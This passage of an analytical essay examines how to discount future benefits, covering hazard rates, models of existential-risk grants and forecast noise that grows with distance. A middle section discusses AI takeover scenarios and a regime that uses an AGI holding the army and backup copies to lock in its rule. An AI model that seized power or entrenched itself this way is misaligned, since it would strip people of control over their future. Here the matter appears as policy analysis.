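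Mintz-Woo's conditions only partly answer Parfit's other objection, that predictions do not become less reliable by a fixed percentage each year. Under these conditions, the chance that a cancelling event has already happened can only rise with time, so it makes sense to discount later benefits more. But the conditions do not imply that the chance rises at a constant rate, so a planner who assumes this needs separate evidence.

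The philosopher John Broome would rather add up the value of every scenario, weighted by its probability, which is more transparent and works for any kind of event. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal, but replies that it forces the planner to put a value on human extinction. Some philosophers set that value at zero, and others think it cannot be compared with anything. With a hazard rate, the planner only needs to know that the value is the same under every policy.

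Broome also thinks discounting makes moral judgments depend absurdly on when people make them. People living before Caesar's wars would have counted the World Wars as less bad than Caesar's, though we can see that the World Wars were far worse. At a discount rate of 0.12% a year, someone in Caesar's time would have given deaths two thousand years later about 9% of the weight of deaths around them. Mintz-Woo replies that we know the World Wars happened, while for the earlier people they were one possible future among many. This is a good defence of a hazard rate, but it doesn't justify pure time preference.

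### A risk that the work itself reduces

Mintz-Woo's 0.1% covers extinction from every cause except climate change, so it includes extinction caused by AI. That is reasonable for a climate planner, because sea walls do not affect the chance that AI kills everyone and would protect nobody if it did.

For someone deciding whether to fund AI safety research, the same event fails the test. The research aims to change the probability of catastrophe, so that probability can't be treated as independent of the choice. If people survive, the options are not equally good afterwards either, because the research may affect how the AI systems then in power treat them, or whether they can regain control. Only extinction leaves nothing for the research to improve, but its probability still depends on the choice.

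Discounting for a risk that a project would remove can make the most valuable work look nearly worthless. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI will destroy humanity in 2040, and a project would remove that risk entirely. The project saves 90% of the value of everything after 2040. A planner who has already included the AI risk in the discount factor counts everything after 2040 at a tenth of its value, so credits the project with only 9%. This credit would approach zero as the chance of catastrophe approached 100%.

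The discount rate should still include background risk, which the project cannot change. If other AI systems could destroy humanity in 2200 whatever happens now, that risk shortens the expected future that the project protects, just as the risk of an asteroid impact does.

### A million dollars for health or for survival

Tarsney separates these risks by using one number for the work's effect and another for events that might later cancel it. He imagines a charity with $1 million to spend. It could fund public health in poor countries, where vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. The money would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 life-years at thirty healthy years each. Or the charity could try to prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, for example by funding research on engineered pandemics.

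He counts the benefits of the survival grant only from the year 3022. The grant raises the probability that humanity is still alive then by p. He thinks that if everyone spent all their working time for the next thousand years on survival, they could raise the odds by at least one percentage point. That would take 10^16 hours. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so p is two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10^−14.

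After 3022, the grant's effect lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event. One such event is a later catastrophe, after which humanity would be gone whether or not the grant had worked. Another is the arrival of a new civilisation, which would take humanity's place if humanity had gone extinct. The chance that neither has happened t years after 3022 is e^(−rt), where r is their combined yearly rate.

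In his steady-state version, humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion life-years a year until the planet becomes uninhabitable in 500 million years. Multiplying this output by p gives 0.00012 life-years, about an hour of healthy life, for each year the difference lasts. The difference would have to last about 83 million years to match the health grant, so r must be below roughly 0.000000012 a year.

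In the cubic-growth version, people start settling other stars in 3022. They spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, and

∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴

when the sum runs from zero to infinity. Within our own galaxy, cutting r to a tenth therefore makes the grant ten thousand times as valuable. The survival grant wins if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years.

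| Hazard rate per year after 3022 | Survival grant, humanity stays on Earth | Survival grant, humanity settles the stars | Health grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12 life-years | 3.4 life-years | 10,000 life-years |
| 0.01% | 1.2 | 33,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 12 | 330 million | 10,000 |
| 0.0001% | 120 | 470 billion | 10,000 |

If Stern's 0.1% hazard rate lasted forever, the health grant would be the better choice in both versions. But p matters as much as r, and Tarsney deliberately chose a low value for p. He cites another estimate, that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which gives a p of at least 10^−7 per million dollars. With p at 10^−7 and a hazard rate of 0.1%, the survival grant is worth 600,000 life-years, even if nobody ever leaves Earth.

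Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that the model only starts to discount after a thousand years. Someone who doubts that we can predict even ten years ahead will not accept that the first thousand will go as planned. They have a point, because p has to account for everything that might go wrong before 3022. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years after escaping a catastrophe. At 1% a year, the chance is about one in 22,000. An estimate of how much a grant reduces the risk over the next few decades is therefore too high to use as p until it is multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest of the thousand years.

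Friedman and colleagues also point out that preventing extinction may be worth it for the sake of people alive today. They put the loss at 28 billion life-years, but 7 billion people with forty years left each would lose 280 billion. With the corrected figure, a million dollars does more good through the survival grant if it lowers the chance of near-term extinction by more than about one in 28 million, even without counting future generations. Tarsney's p is far below this threshold, and the estimate of 10^−7 is above it.

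### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Nobody knows r, so Tarsney allows for a range of values. As with Weitzman's interest rates, the lowest values affect the average most. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars or, if it does, less than the same chance that r is at most one in a million a year. Together, these minimum probabilities give a one-in-a-million chance of a grant worth 470 billion life-years. That chance alone adds about 470,000 life-years to the expected value, 47 times as much as the health grant provides.

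The result depends on extremely small probabilities. The chance that the future is this favourable and that the grant makes the difference is about 2 × 10^−20. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such small chances of enormous payoffs decide what to do. Many suspect that expected value goes wrong here, but they have not agreed on a replacement. Tarsney suggests measuring the problem by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and finding how much must be removed before the ranking changes. On pessimistic assumptions, removing outcomes with a total probability of around 10^−18 might be enough. If p is 10^−7 and the favourable assumptions are each more likely than not, it could take 10^−8 or more.

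Some of these small probabilities are less worrying than others. The survival grant has a tiny p largely because $1 million is a tiny part of what humanity could spend, and a large enough effort would raise the chance of survival by a whole percentage point. Buying one brick for a hospital is similar. The one-in-a-million chance of a favourable future is different, because spending more does not improve it. If r turns out to be 0.1% a year, every grant of this kind achieves little beyond the next few thousand years.

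People can also disagree widely about these guesses. One reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested the chance of the most ambitious kinds of space settlement might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits he cannot prove it.

### If the danger never ends

People who work on existential risk often think the danger this century is high. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a higher risk often makes reducing it less important, because if the danger continues, the future we save is likely to be shorter.

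Suppose that each century of human life is worth v and that humanity has the same chance R of dying out in every century. Surviving this century is then worth v/R, because humanity can expect 1/R centuries in total. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving by fR. Multiplying the two gives

fR × v/R = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because R cancels out of the calculation. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 years of human life when R is 0.2%, but only six months when R is 20%.

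Growth in the value of future centuries makes reducing risk more valuable, but the gain is much smaller when risk is high. If the value of each century rises with the square of its number, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century when R is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times as much when R is 20%. If every century has the same value and R stays at 20%, a project that cut the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth five-ninths of a century.

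Thorstad concludes that this work is probably not astronomically valuable, though it might still be very good. Its value again depends on p. At a constant risk of 20% a century, a grant that cuts this century's risk by 10^−7 yields about 300,000 life-years, thirty times as many as Tarsney's health grant.

The usual reply is that the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations go through a "time of perils" when they gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it. Thorstad models this as a risk of R a century for N centuries, followed by a much lower risk. If S is the value of the safe future, cutting this century's risk by f is worth

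fv[1 − (1 − R)^N] + fR(1 − R)^(N−1) S

The left-hand term is the project's gain during the dangerous period, which is at most fv. The right-hand term is the chance that this century's work makes the difference, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of reaching safety. The table gives Thorstad's results, in present centuries of human life, for a 10% cut when R is 20%.

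| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Work to reduce a danger is worth most if the danger is brief and little risk remains afterwards. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

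He doubts that either requirement holds. Some writers expect humanity to grow wiser, but he finds no account of how this would cut the risk a thousandfold. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that in this model the danger comes from consumption, while the threats that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand this century, and a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars.

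Reducing risk can be valuable even if a safe future is unlikely. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a scenario of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% should value a 10% cut in risk at 16 centuries or more, because the favourable case contributes most of the expected value. The worry about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to a chance of one in ten, though it would apply to one in a billion.

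*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad's work, makes an argument he leaves out, that AI itself might end the danger. An asteroid could strike in any century, but humanity may face the danger from superintelligence only once. If such an AI is impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, it will not kill us later. A friendly superintelligence might also remove the other dangers. The reply adds that even if the risk is constant, it may be much lower than Stern's 0.1% a year, since the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern overstated it at least tenfold.

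The single-trial argument must also assume that someone gains lasting control of all later AI development, because surviving one superintelligence doesn't prevent somebody from building another with different goals. Such control would make extinction less likely, but a permanent dictatorship would need it too.

### How long AI outcomes would last

Extinction is the most durable outcome, but the difference it makes could still end if another civilisation replaced ours. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If no other species did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. If these successors were as good as us, preventing human extinction would be worth about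 75% less than it seems. But they would take a very long time to appear. Tarsney assumes the chance of their arriving is at most one in a million each year, so they hardly affect a calculation covering the next hundred thousand years.

An AI that took power might build a civilisation, with or without humans. Preventing a takeover therefore changes who runs the future more than whether there is one. MacAskill concludes that someone who thinks we can predict nothing about the long run except that extinction is bad has no long-run reason to prevent an AI takeover. To have one, they would have to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. If they can make that judgment, he argues, they can probably make others, such as whether a particular country should dominate the world.

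The outcome with the most disputed lifespan is a human regime that uses AI to stay in power. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly any mental work that people can, could remove the causes that have made regimes and values unstable in the past. These include foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favour new values. In MacAskill's summary, a government that dominates the world writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. The government gives this AGI control over the police and army, which consist of machines that obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all. When later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same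 goals.

A regime does not need to be permanently secure from the start. MacAskill suggests that leaders who are secure for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty, which he calls lock-in escape velocity. If a regime has a 10% chance of falling in every decade, its chance of lasting 1,270 years is less than two in a million. If it instead has a 10% chance of falling in each period, and the periods start at a decade and double in length, seven periods cover 1,270 years and its chance of surviving them is 48%. Its expected lifespan is then limited only by how long the world stays habitable. Assuming a constant hazard rate would badly understate how long such a regime might last.

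MacAskill personally estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. Several steps in his argument are open to doubt. To lock in its rules, a regime must be able to give an AI a complicated goal and keep it fixed, which nobody can yet do reliably, and failure would probably lead to an AI takeover. The regime must also defeat its rivals or be safe from their attacks. There is little historical support for such lasting control, and Thorstad finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today to reduce risk would have descendants millions of years from now. But he sets aside the possibility that AI might enforce the rules, so his doubts do not apply to MacAskill's main mechanism.

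Tarsney thinks r may be higher for work on institutions or values than for preventing extinction, because repeal or imitation cuts short the effect of most reforms. The same applies to work that stops a regime from becoming permanent. If the world stays open to new attempts, and each decade brings a 5% chance that one will succeed, then stopping this decade's attempt delays a permanent regime by about two hundred years on average. Protecting the future for longer would mean making later attempts fail too. An AI-enforced constitution that guaranteed free elections might do so, but people would have to live with any mistakes in it for as long as it lasted.

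## Discounting for predictions that grow noisier with distance

A hazard rate allows for events that cancel a benefit, but not for the chance that the estimate of the benefit was poor to begin with. Suppose an analyst predicts that a reform will add 100 life-years in 2200. Even if nothing undoes the reform, the true figure could easily be 10, or minus 50. Someone who cares as much about people in 2200 as about people today still has reason to trust that prediction less than a similar one about next year.

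### How far to trust a rough estimate

*Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses restaurant reviews as a simple example. A new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the older one, because three reviews are weak evidence. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, allows for this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. The average of the real reviews is the signal, the belief that a beer is probably about average is the prior, and the adjusted score is the posterior.

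Charities have no reviews to count, so GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the equivalent for estimates with a margin of error. The answer assumes that both the true effects and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The posterior is then an average of the signal and the prior, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Let s be the signal, n the variance of its noise and σ² the variance of the prior. If the prior has a mean of zero, then

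posterior = (s/n + 0/σ²) / (1/n + 1/σ²) = s × 1 / (1 + n/σ²)

The fraction on the right is the weight to give the signal. It depends only on how large the noise is compared with the spread of true effects.

*How much do you believe your results* describes an imaginary government agency that runs trials of two thousand treatments whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1. In half of the trials, the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, so the results should get a weight of 50%. In the rest, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and therefore a variance of 9, so the weight is 10%. The noisy trials produce nearly all of the highest results. But once the agency shrinks each result according to its weight, the ten most promising treatments almost certainly all come from the precise trials. People who rank projects by raw estimates will therefore tend to put those with the least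 reliable estimates at the top.

Shrinking an estimate in this way gives the correct expected value for someone with that prior, without adding a penalty for risk. But it suits only signals that would average out to the truth if researchers repeated the measurement many times. An expert's considered best guess already includes a prior, so shrinking it again would count the same doubt twice. Tarsney's figure for how much a million dollars improves humanity's chances is closer to a considered guess than to a measurement, so applying the full discount to it would be a mistake.

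### A patient person who looks impatient

To turn this into a discount for time, we have to assume that noise grows with distance. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, modelled a person with no pure time preference who can picture the value of future events only with some error, and whose errors are larger for more distant events. If n(t) is the variance of the noise for an event t years ahead, the weight on the signal is

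D(t) = 1 / (1 + n(t)/σ²)

If the variance grows by the same amount c each year, this becomes

D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt), where α = c/σ²

This curve is a hyperbola. Someone who saw only this person's choices would conclude that the person cared less about the future, which is why Gabaix and Laibson call the effect "as-if discounting". The table compares the hyperbola with ordinary exponential discounting that starts at the same rate, 1.6% a year, which comes from trials of aid programmes.

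| Years ahead | Weight with steadily growing noise | Yearly discount rate at that point | Weight at a constant 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.6% | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.2% | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.09% | 0.0000001 |

Hyperbolic and constant-rate discounting are almost the same for a decade or so, then diverge enormously. The hyperbolic rate is α/(1 + αt), which falls towards zero. Noise produces a constant rate only if its variance grows exponentially. To justify 1% a year for a thousand years, the noise variance would have to reach about 21,000 times the prior variance, compared with 16 times under the steady growth in the table. Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions behind this heroic. Errors about one century could conceivably multiply the errors about the next, but an analyst who uses a constant rate for forecast uncertainty is assuming that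 they do, usually without saying so.

An uncertain hazard rate can produce exactly the same curve, much as Weitzman's uncertain interest rates produced a falling discount rate. But research can reduce noise, whereas studying asteroids does not by itself make one less likely to hit us. If the agency improved its worst trials until their noise had a standard deviation of 1, the weight on their results would rise from 10% to 50%. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys, choosing between abstract rewards on a screen, behaved as if a reward lost 10% of its value for each second of delay. The same monkeys showed very little discounting in a task that resembled foraging. Gabaix and Laibson stress that this kind of discounting has no moral force and would disappear in someone who was fully informed.

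It also leads to predictable changes of mind. With α at 1.6%, a patient person would on average choose 100 life-years now over 150 life-years in 50 years, because the later benefit counts as only 83. If both benefits were 200 years further away, they would count as 24 and 30, and the person would choose the later one. The reversal happens here because the near option has become clearer, whereas economists often treat such reversals as a failure of self-control. Binding oneself in advance, which they often recommend, would only throw information away in this case.

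### Comparing near-term and long-term projects

Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, used the same discount factor to compare two charitable projects of equal cost. One provides bed nets against malaria, with an estimated yield of 100 life-years a year for 70 years. The other is predicted to yield nothing for 200 years, then 50 life-years a year until year 1,000. Taken literally, these estimates give the long-term project a total of 40,000 life-years and the bed nets 7,000.

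When noise grows steadily, b life-years a year from year t₁ to year t₂ have a total weight of

(b/α) × ln[(1 + αt₂) / (1 + αt₁)]

| α per year | Bed nets | Long-term project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,800 | 25,500 |
| 1% | 5,300 | 6,500 |
| 10% | 2,100 | 800 |

The two projects tie when α is about 1.4%. If we discounted exponentially at 1.4% instead, the long-term project would be worth about 220 life-years, compared with about 4,500 for the bed nets, so the shape of the discount matters at least as much as its starting rate.

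Webb also considered a benefit that never ends, with noise variance that grows in proportion to t^β. If β is 1 or less, the total weight of the benefit is infinite, and the long-term project beats any near-term one. If β is more than 1, the total is finite and the near-term project may win. But the infinite total builds up extremely slowly. With β at 1 and α at 1.6%, a steady benefit that started today and lasted a billion years would count as about 1,040 undiscounted years of that benefit. Even over finite spans like this, accepting the model means giving up most of the astronomical value that makes the far future seem so important.

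### What development trials show about noise

How fast noise grows is an empirical question. David Bernard tried to answer it in *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, written for the think tank Rethink Priorities. He compared the long-run results of aid programme trials with predictions based on early data.

The predictions came from the surrogate index, a method that Athey, Chetty and colleagues describe in *The Surrogate Index* (2025). It uses early results to predict late ones, as cancer researchers use tumour size to predict deaths. An analyst uses a survey of people outside the trial that records both outcomes, such as earnings a few years after school and earnings in middle age, to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early one. The analyst then applies the model to everyone in the trial. The predicted long-run effect is the average forecast for people who received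 the programme minus the average forecast for those who did not.

According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index (2026)*, the method works only if the trial is a fair comparison, the programme affects the late outcome only through the early ones, and early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the survey and the trial. A deworming programme that raised adult earnings through some change nobody measured in childhood would violate the second condition.

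Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method on nine trials. Bernard's study of noise used eight:

| Programme | Country | Years of follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Deworming | Kenya | 20 |
| Conditional cash transfer | Colombia | 12 |
| Cash grant | Uganda | 9 |
| Grant and HIV course | Kenya | 7 |
| "Graduation" programme for poor households | India | 7 |
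| Psychotherapy | Pakistan | 7 |
| Conditional cash transfer | Mexico | 6 |
| Cash grant | Sri Lanka | 5 |

He measured every effect in standard deviations of the untreated group, so that he could compare effects on income with effects on height. The predictions were on average 0.047 standard deviations too low, and he corrected for this. He used the remaining squared errors as his measure of noise.

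Bernard compared forecasts of the same outcome made at different times. For instance, he could compare a forecast of deworming's effect on income in year 10 based on two years of data with one based on six. Simply comparing short forecasts with long ones would be misleading, because researchers may attempt long forecasts only on easy questions.

The variance of the noise grew by 0.0009 a year, with a standard error of 0.0011. The estimate is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.0013 to 0.0031). He set the prior variance to 0.054, the variance of the true long-run effects in the trials. Dividing 0.0009 by 0.054 gives an α of about 1.7%, or 1.6% with unrounded inputs. He then extended the line far beyond the data, which he calls a heroic assumption.

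| How noise grows | Years until the weight falls to 10% | Years until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily, central estimate | 561 | 6,168 |
| Steadily, upper end of the 95% interval | 158 | 1,735 |
| Steadily, without comparing forecasts of the same outcome | 187 | 2,047 |
| The same, upper end of the 95% interval | 84 | 923 |
| Faster and faster (β = 3/2) | 68 | 337 |
| More and more slowly (β = 2/3) | 13,276 | 484,318 |

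In Webb's example, Bernard's central estimate makes the bed nets worth about 4,700 life-years and the long-term project about 4,400. At the upper end of the interval, the bed nets are worth about twice as much as the project. The interval also includes no growth in noise, in which case the project would be worth almost six times as much as the bed nets. The trials therefore don't establish which option is better, even in this simple comparison.

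### How much the 561 years can bear

We can infer very little about year 561 from twenty years of data. Only the deworming trial followed people for more than twelve years, so all the data on longer forecasts come from one programme in one country. Everyone in these trials will also be dead long before year 561. A forecast for that year would have to predict how a cash grant affects the recipients' distant descendants and the economy around them, and its errors may grow quite differently from errors in forecasts about the recipients themselves.

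However, the two cases in which growth speeds up or slows down overstate the uncertainty about the shape of the curve. Bernard kept the coefficient of 0.0009 and changed only the exponent, so all three curves agree after one year but already differ widely after ten. If they agreed at ten years instead, where there is some evidence, the weight would fall to 10% after about 150 to 4,200 years, depending on the curve, which is still a very wide range.

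His model also leaves out the noise present in even immediate predictions. The prediction errors had a standard deviation of 0.133, or a variance of about 0.018, which would take twenty years to build up at 0.0009 a year. This suggests that much of the error has little to do with distance. If we add this variance to the formula at every date, an immediate prediction gets a weight of only about 75%, but the weight still takes about 540 years to fall to 10%, compared with 561 without it. Leaving out the initial noise therefore slightly favours near-term projects.

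The selection of trials may have the opposite effect. Researchers are more likely to return years later to programmes they expect to have lasting effects, and such effects may be easier to predict. Bernard warns that this could make noise seem to grow more slowly than it does.

**The centre of the prior.** Noise moves an estimate towards the prior mean, which looks like discounting only when that mean is zero. Bernard defends a prior mean of zero for a randomly chosen project, since most social programmes don't work. A funder choosing from a list that experts have already filtered should start higher. If the signal is 1 and the noise is as large as the spread of the prior, the posterior mean is 0.5 for a prior mean of zero and 0.75 for a prior mean of 0.5. Gabaix and Laibson point out that the effect can reverse. If most events of some kind are worth 1 and a particular one is truly worth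 0.5, people will on average value it more highly the further away it is.

Bernard assumes that the prior variance, the spread of possible true effects, is the same at every distance. If it instead grows in proportion to the noise, the weight stops depending on distance and the discount for time vanishes. Slower growth also makes a large difference. For example, if the prior variance doubles over the first century and keeps growing by the same amount each century, the weight on a signal never falls below 38% under Bernard's central estimate for noise.

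A commenter on Bernard's post argued that the prior variance should instead shrink, because an action now can make a much bigger difference in ten years than in ten million. If the variance halves every century, the weight falls to 10% after about 170 years. Each assumption seems right for some actions. The possible effects of a cash grant do narrow with time, as Moore thought was true of most acts. But an action that might prevent extinction could make a difference as large as the whole human population in the year 3000, so a shrinking variance would be hard to defend for such an action.

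**Normal distributions.** Assuming normal distributions also determines how much weight to give claims of vast benefits. GiveWell considered an estimate of X whose standard error is also X, with a prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean is X/(1 + X²), so an estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001. The more extravagant the claim, the less it counts, so tiny chances of enormous payoffs would no longer be a problem for expected value calculations.

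But the prior largely determines the result before any evidence arrives. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 puts the probability of a true effect larger than 10 at about one in 10^23, which is hard to justify for anything as poorly understood as the long-run effects of AI. Bernard himself notes that a prior about AI may have two peaks, one for things going very well and one for things going very badly.

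Suppose a project has a 0.1% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, and we have a signal whose noise has a standard deviation of 10. If the signal is 100, we should be almost certain that the project works and value it at about 100, but a normal prior with the same mean and variance would give about 9. If the signal is 20, the project almost certainly does nothing, but the normal prior would still give about 2. So the simple weight can make our estimate far too low when the signal is strong and too high when it is weak.

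Uncertainty about the noise itself is a reason for more scepticism. *How much do you believe your results* also considers trials whose noise levels are unknown, though most have a standard deviation between 1 and 3. The best guess of a treatment's true effect then peaks at 0.57, for a measured result of about 2.8. A larger result lowers the guess, because a badly flawed trial becomes the more likely explanation. One reader replied that if a few treatments are truly ten standard deviations better than average, ordinary noise hardly matters. Which view is right for a field depends on whether huge successes or huge mistakes are more common there, and work on the far future has no record of either.

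Gabaix and Laibson's example of a driver shows how a prior based on ordinary cases can lead to a bad decision in an unusual one. Swerving round a pothole means a loss of 2 and hitting it a loss of 4, but hitting most potholes means a loss of about 1, and this one is hard to see from a distance. If the noise variance is nine times the prior variance, the average driver expects a loss of 1.3 from hitting the pothole, so he stays on course and hits it. The choice was reasonable given what the driver knew, but it was wrong, and a closer look at the road would have been very valuable.

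### When predictions get easier with distance

Webb concedes that his model, in which noise grows steadily, is a poor fit for work aimed at lasting states, such as preventing extinction, because a lasting state is easy to predict once the world has entered it. He thinks Tarsney's model, which uses a hazard rate, fits these cases better, and that his own suits ordinary actions whose effects may fade.

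Bernard replies that his model can still describe work on extinction. Such work makes the world slightly more likely to survive, and the difference in value between a surviving world and an empty one is a stream of benefits like any other. He adds that the numbers in Tarsney's model are much harder to estimate from data. Both points are fair, but neither explains why the noise in that stream would keep growing. If we misjudge how much a project lowers extinction risk in 2040, we misjudge its benefits in 2500 and 3000 by the same proportion. Gabaix and Laibson's own extension supports this, since it puts more weight on a distant signal when value persists from one period to the next.

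A more suitable discount would make a single cut for doubt about whether the project works, then apply a hazard rate for later events that could cancel the benefit. Suppose the noise in the estimate is as large as the spread of the prior, so that the single cut is a half, and the hazard rate is 0.01% a year. A benefit 1,000 years from now then has a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.06 under Bernard's steadily growing noise. Our uncertainty about how good life will be in the year 3000 would justify some further shrinkage, towards what we already expect life to be like then. The size of the single cut matters most, and we can't estimate it from trials of cash grants, because it depends on how well people can predict rare events that nobody has observed.

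## How fast forecast accuracy falls with distance

Bernard's estimate of how noise grows is based on a few aid trials. Other researchers have scored forecasts about weapons, borders, economies and various questions that hobbyists post online. The longest human forecasts reach 25 years and cover subjects that are closer to AI policy than cash grants are.

### Scoring a forecast

If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70% and it rains, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, most often with the Brier score. They write the outcome x as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the forecast probability f, and square the gap:

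Brier score = average of (f − x)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to score 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

For rare events, 0.25 is far too easy a target. If 12% of the events on a list will happen, a person who says 12% every time, with no idea which ones, scores 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11. With a base rate of p, this strategy scores p(1 − p). A fairer measure is the share of that error that a forecaster removes, which forecasters call skill:

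skill = 1 − Brier score / [p(1 − p)]

A forecaster who scores 0.05 when the base rate alone would score 0.10 has a skill of one half. Skill corresponds to the weight on a signal in Bernard's model. If the right weight on a signal is 0.4, using the signal properly removes 40% of the squared error we would make by relying on the prior alone. So if we knew the skill of well-calibrated forecasters (those whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time) at 10, 100 and 1,000 years, we could read the epistemic discount factor directly from their scores.

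### When distant forecasts look better

PredictionBook is a website where hobbyists record predictions and later mark them right or wrong. Charles Dillon, writing for Rethink Priorities, collected 47,548 predictions from the site and sorted them by how long people had to wait for the answer.

| Time until the answer | Predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
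| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

These scores probably improve with distance because people ask different questions about the distant future, so they probably don't justify giving distant predictions more weight than near ones. Suppose a site has easy questions, such as whether a stable monarchy will survive, and hard ones, such as who will win a close election. Forecasters score 0.05 on the easy questions a year ahead and 0.08 five years ahead, and they score 0.20 and 0.24 on the hard ones. Distance makes both kinds harder. But if 80% of the one-year questions are hard and 80% of the five-year questions are easy, the average score improves from 0.17 at one year to 0.11 at five.

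In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav tested whether accuracy falls with distance, using about 45,000 predictions from PredictionBook and a similar number from Metaculus, where moderators settle the questions. Pooling all the forecasts on each site gave correlations between distance and error of 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, both practically zero. Averaging the forecasts on each question and comparing short-lived questions with long-lived ones gave −0.01 and −0.05. Forecasts generally got worse with distance on both sites only when niplav compared early and late forecasts on the same question.

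That comparison shows the direction of the effect but not how far ahead people can forecast. niplav also fitted curves to estimate the distance at which forecasts become no better than chance. For forecasts on the same Metaculus question, an exponential curve gave an average of 4.4 years, and a logistic curve gave 5 × 10^20 years. The data extend only to ten years, so nearly all of that difference comes from the choice of curve.

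Dillon found that accuracy on Metaculus fell slightly with distance, with Brier scores of 0.151 for questions less than a year from resolution and between 0.167 and 0.169 for later ones. The loss may be small because many of the same questions appear in several of his Metaculus groups, at different distances from resolution. Accuracy varied more between forecasters. PredictionBook users with a single prediction scored 0.245, hardly better than saying 50%, while those with more than a hundred averaged 0.153.

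Forecasters on both sites also overestimated how likely events were to happen, and this bias was larger for events further in the future. Dillon's rough correction for experienced PredictionBook users turns a 50% forecast into about 45% if the answer is less than a year away and about 32% if it is more than five years away, though he warns against taking these numbers too seriously. Averaging many forecasts reduces random errors but does not correct a bias that the forecasters share.

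Professional forecasters have the same problem with question choice. Staff at the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, write predictions into their notes on the grants they make. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743, and they found no clear relationship between accuracy and distance. But the staff chose what to predict, and only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead. The foundation concluded only that shorter forecasts aren't inherently easier among those its staff choose to make. Its overall Brier score was 0.217, so accuracy had little room to fall with distance.

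### Old forecasts that nobody can score

Testing ten-year forecasts properly takes ten years. To avoid the wait, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for old predictions for the same foundation, but concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is difficult to learn much from them.

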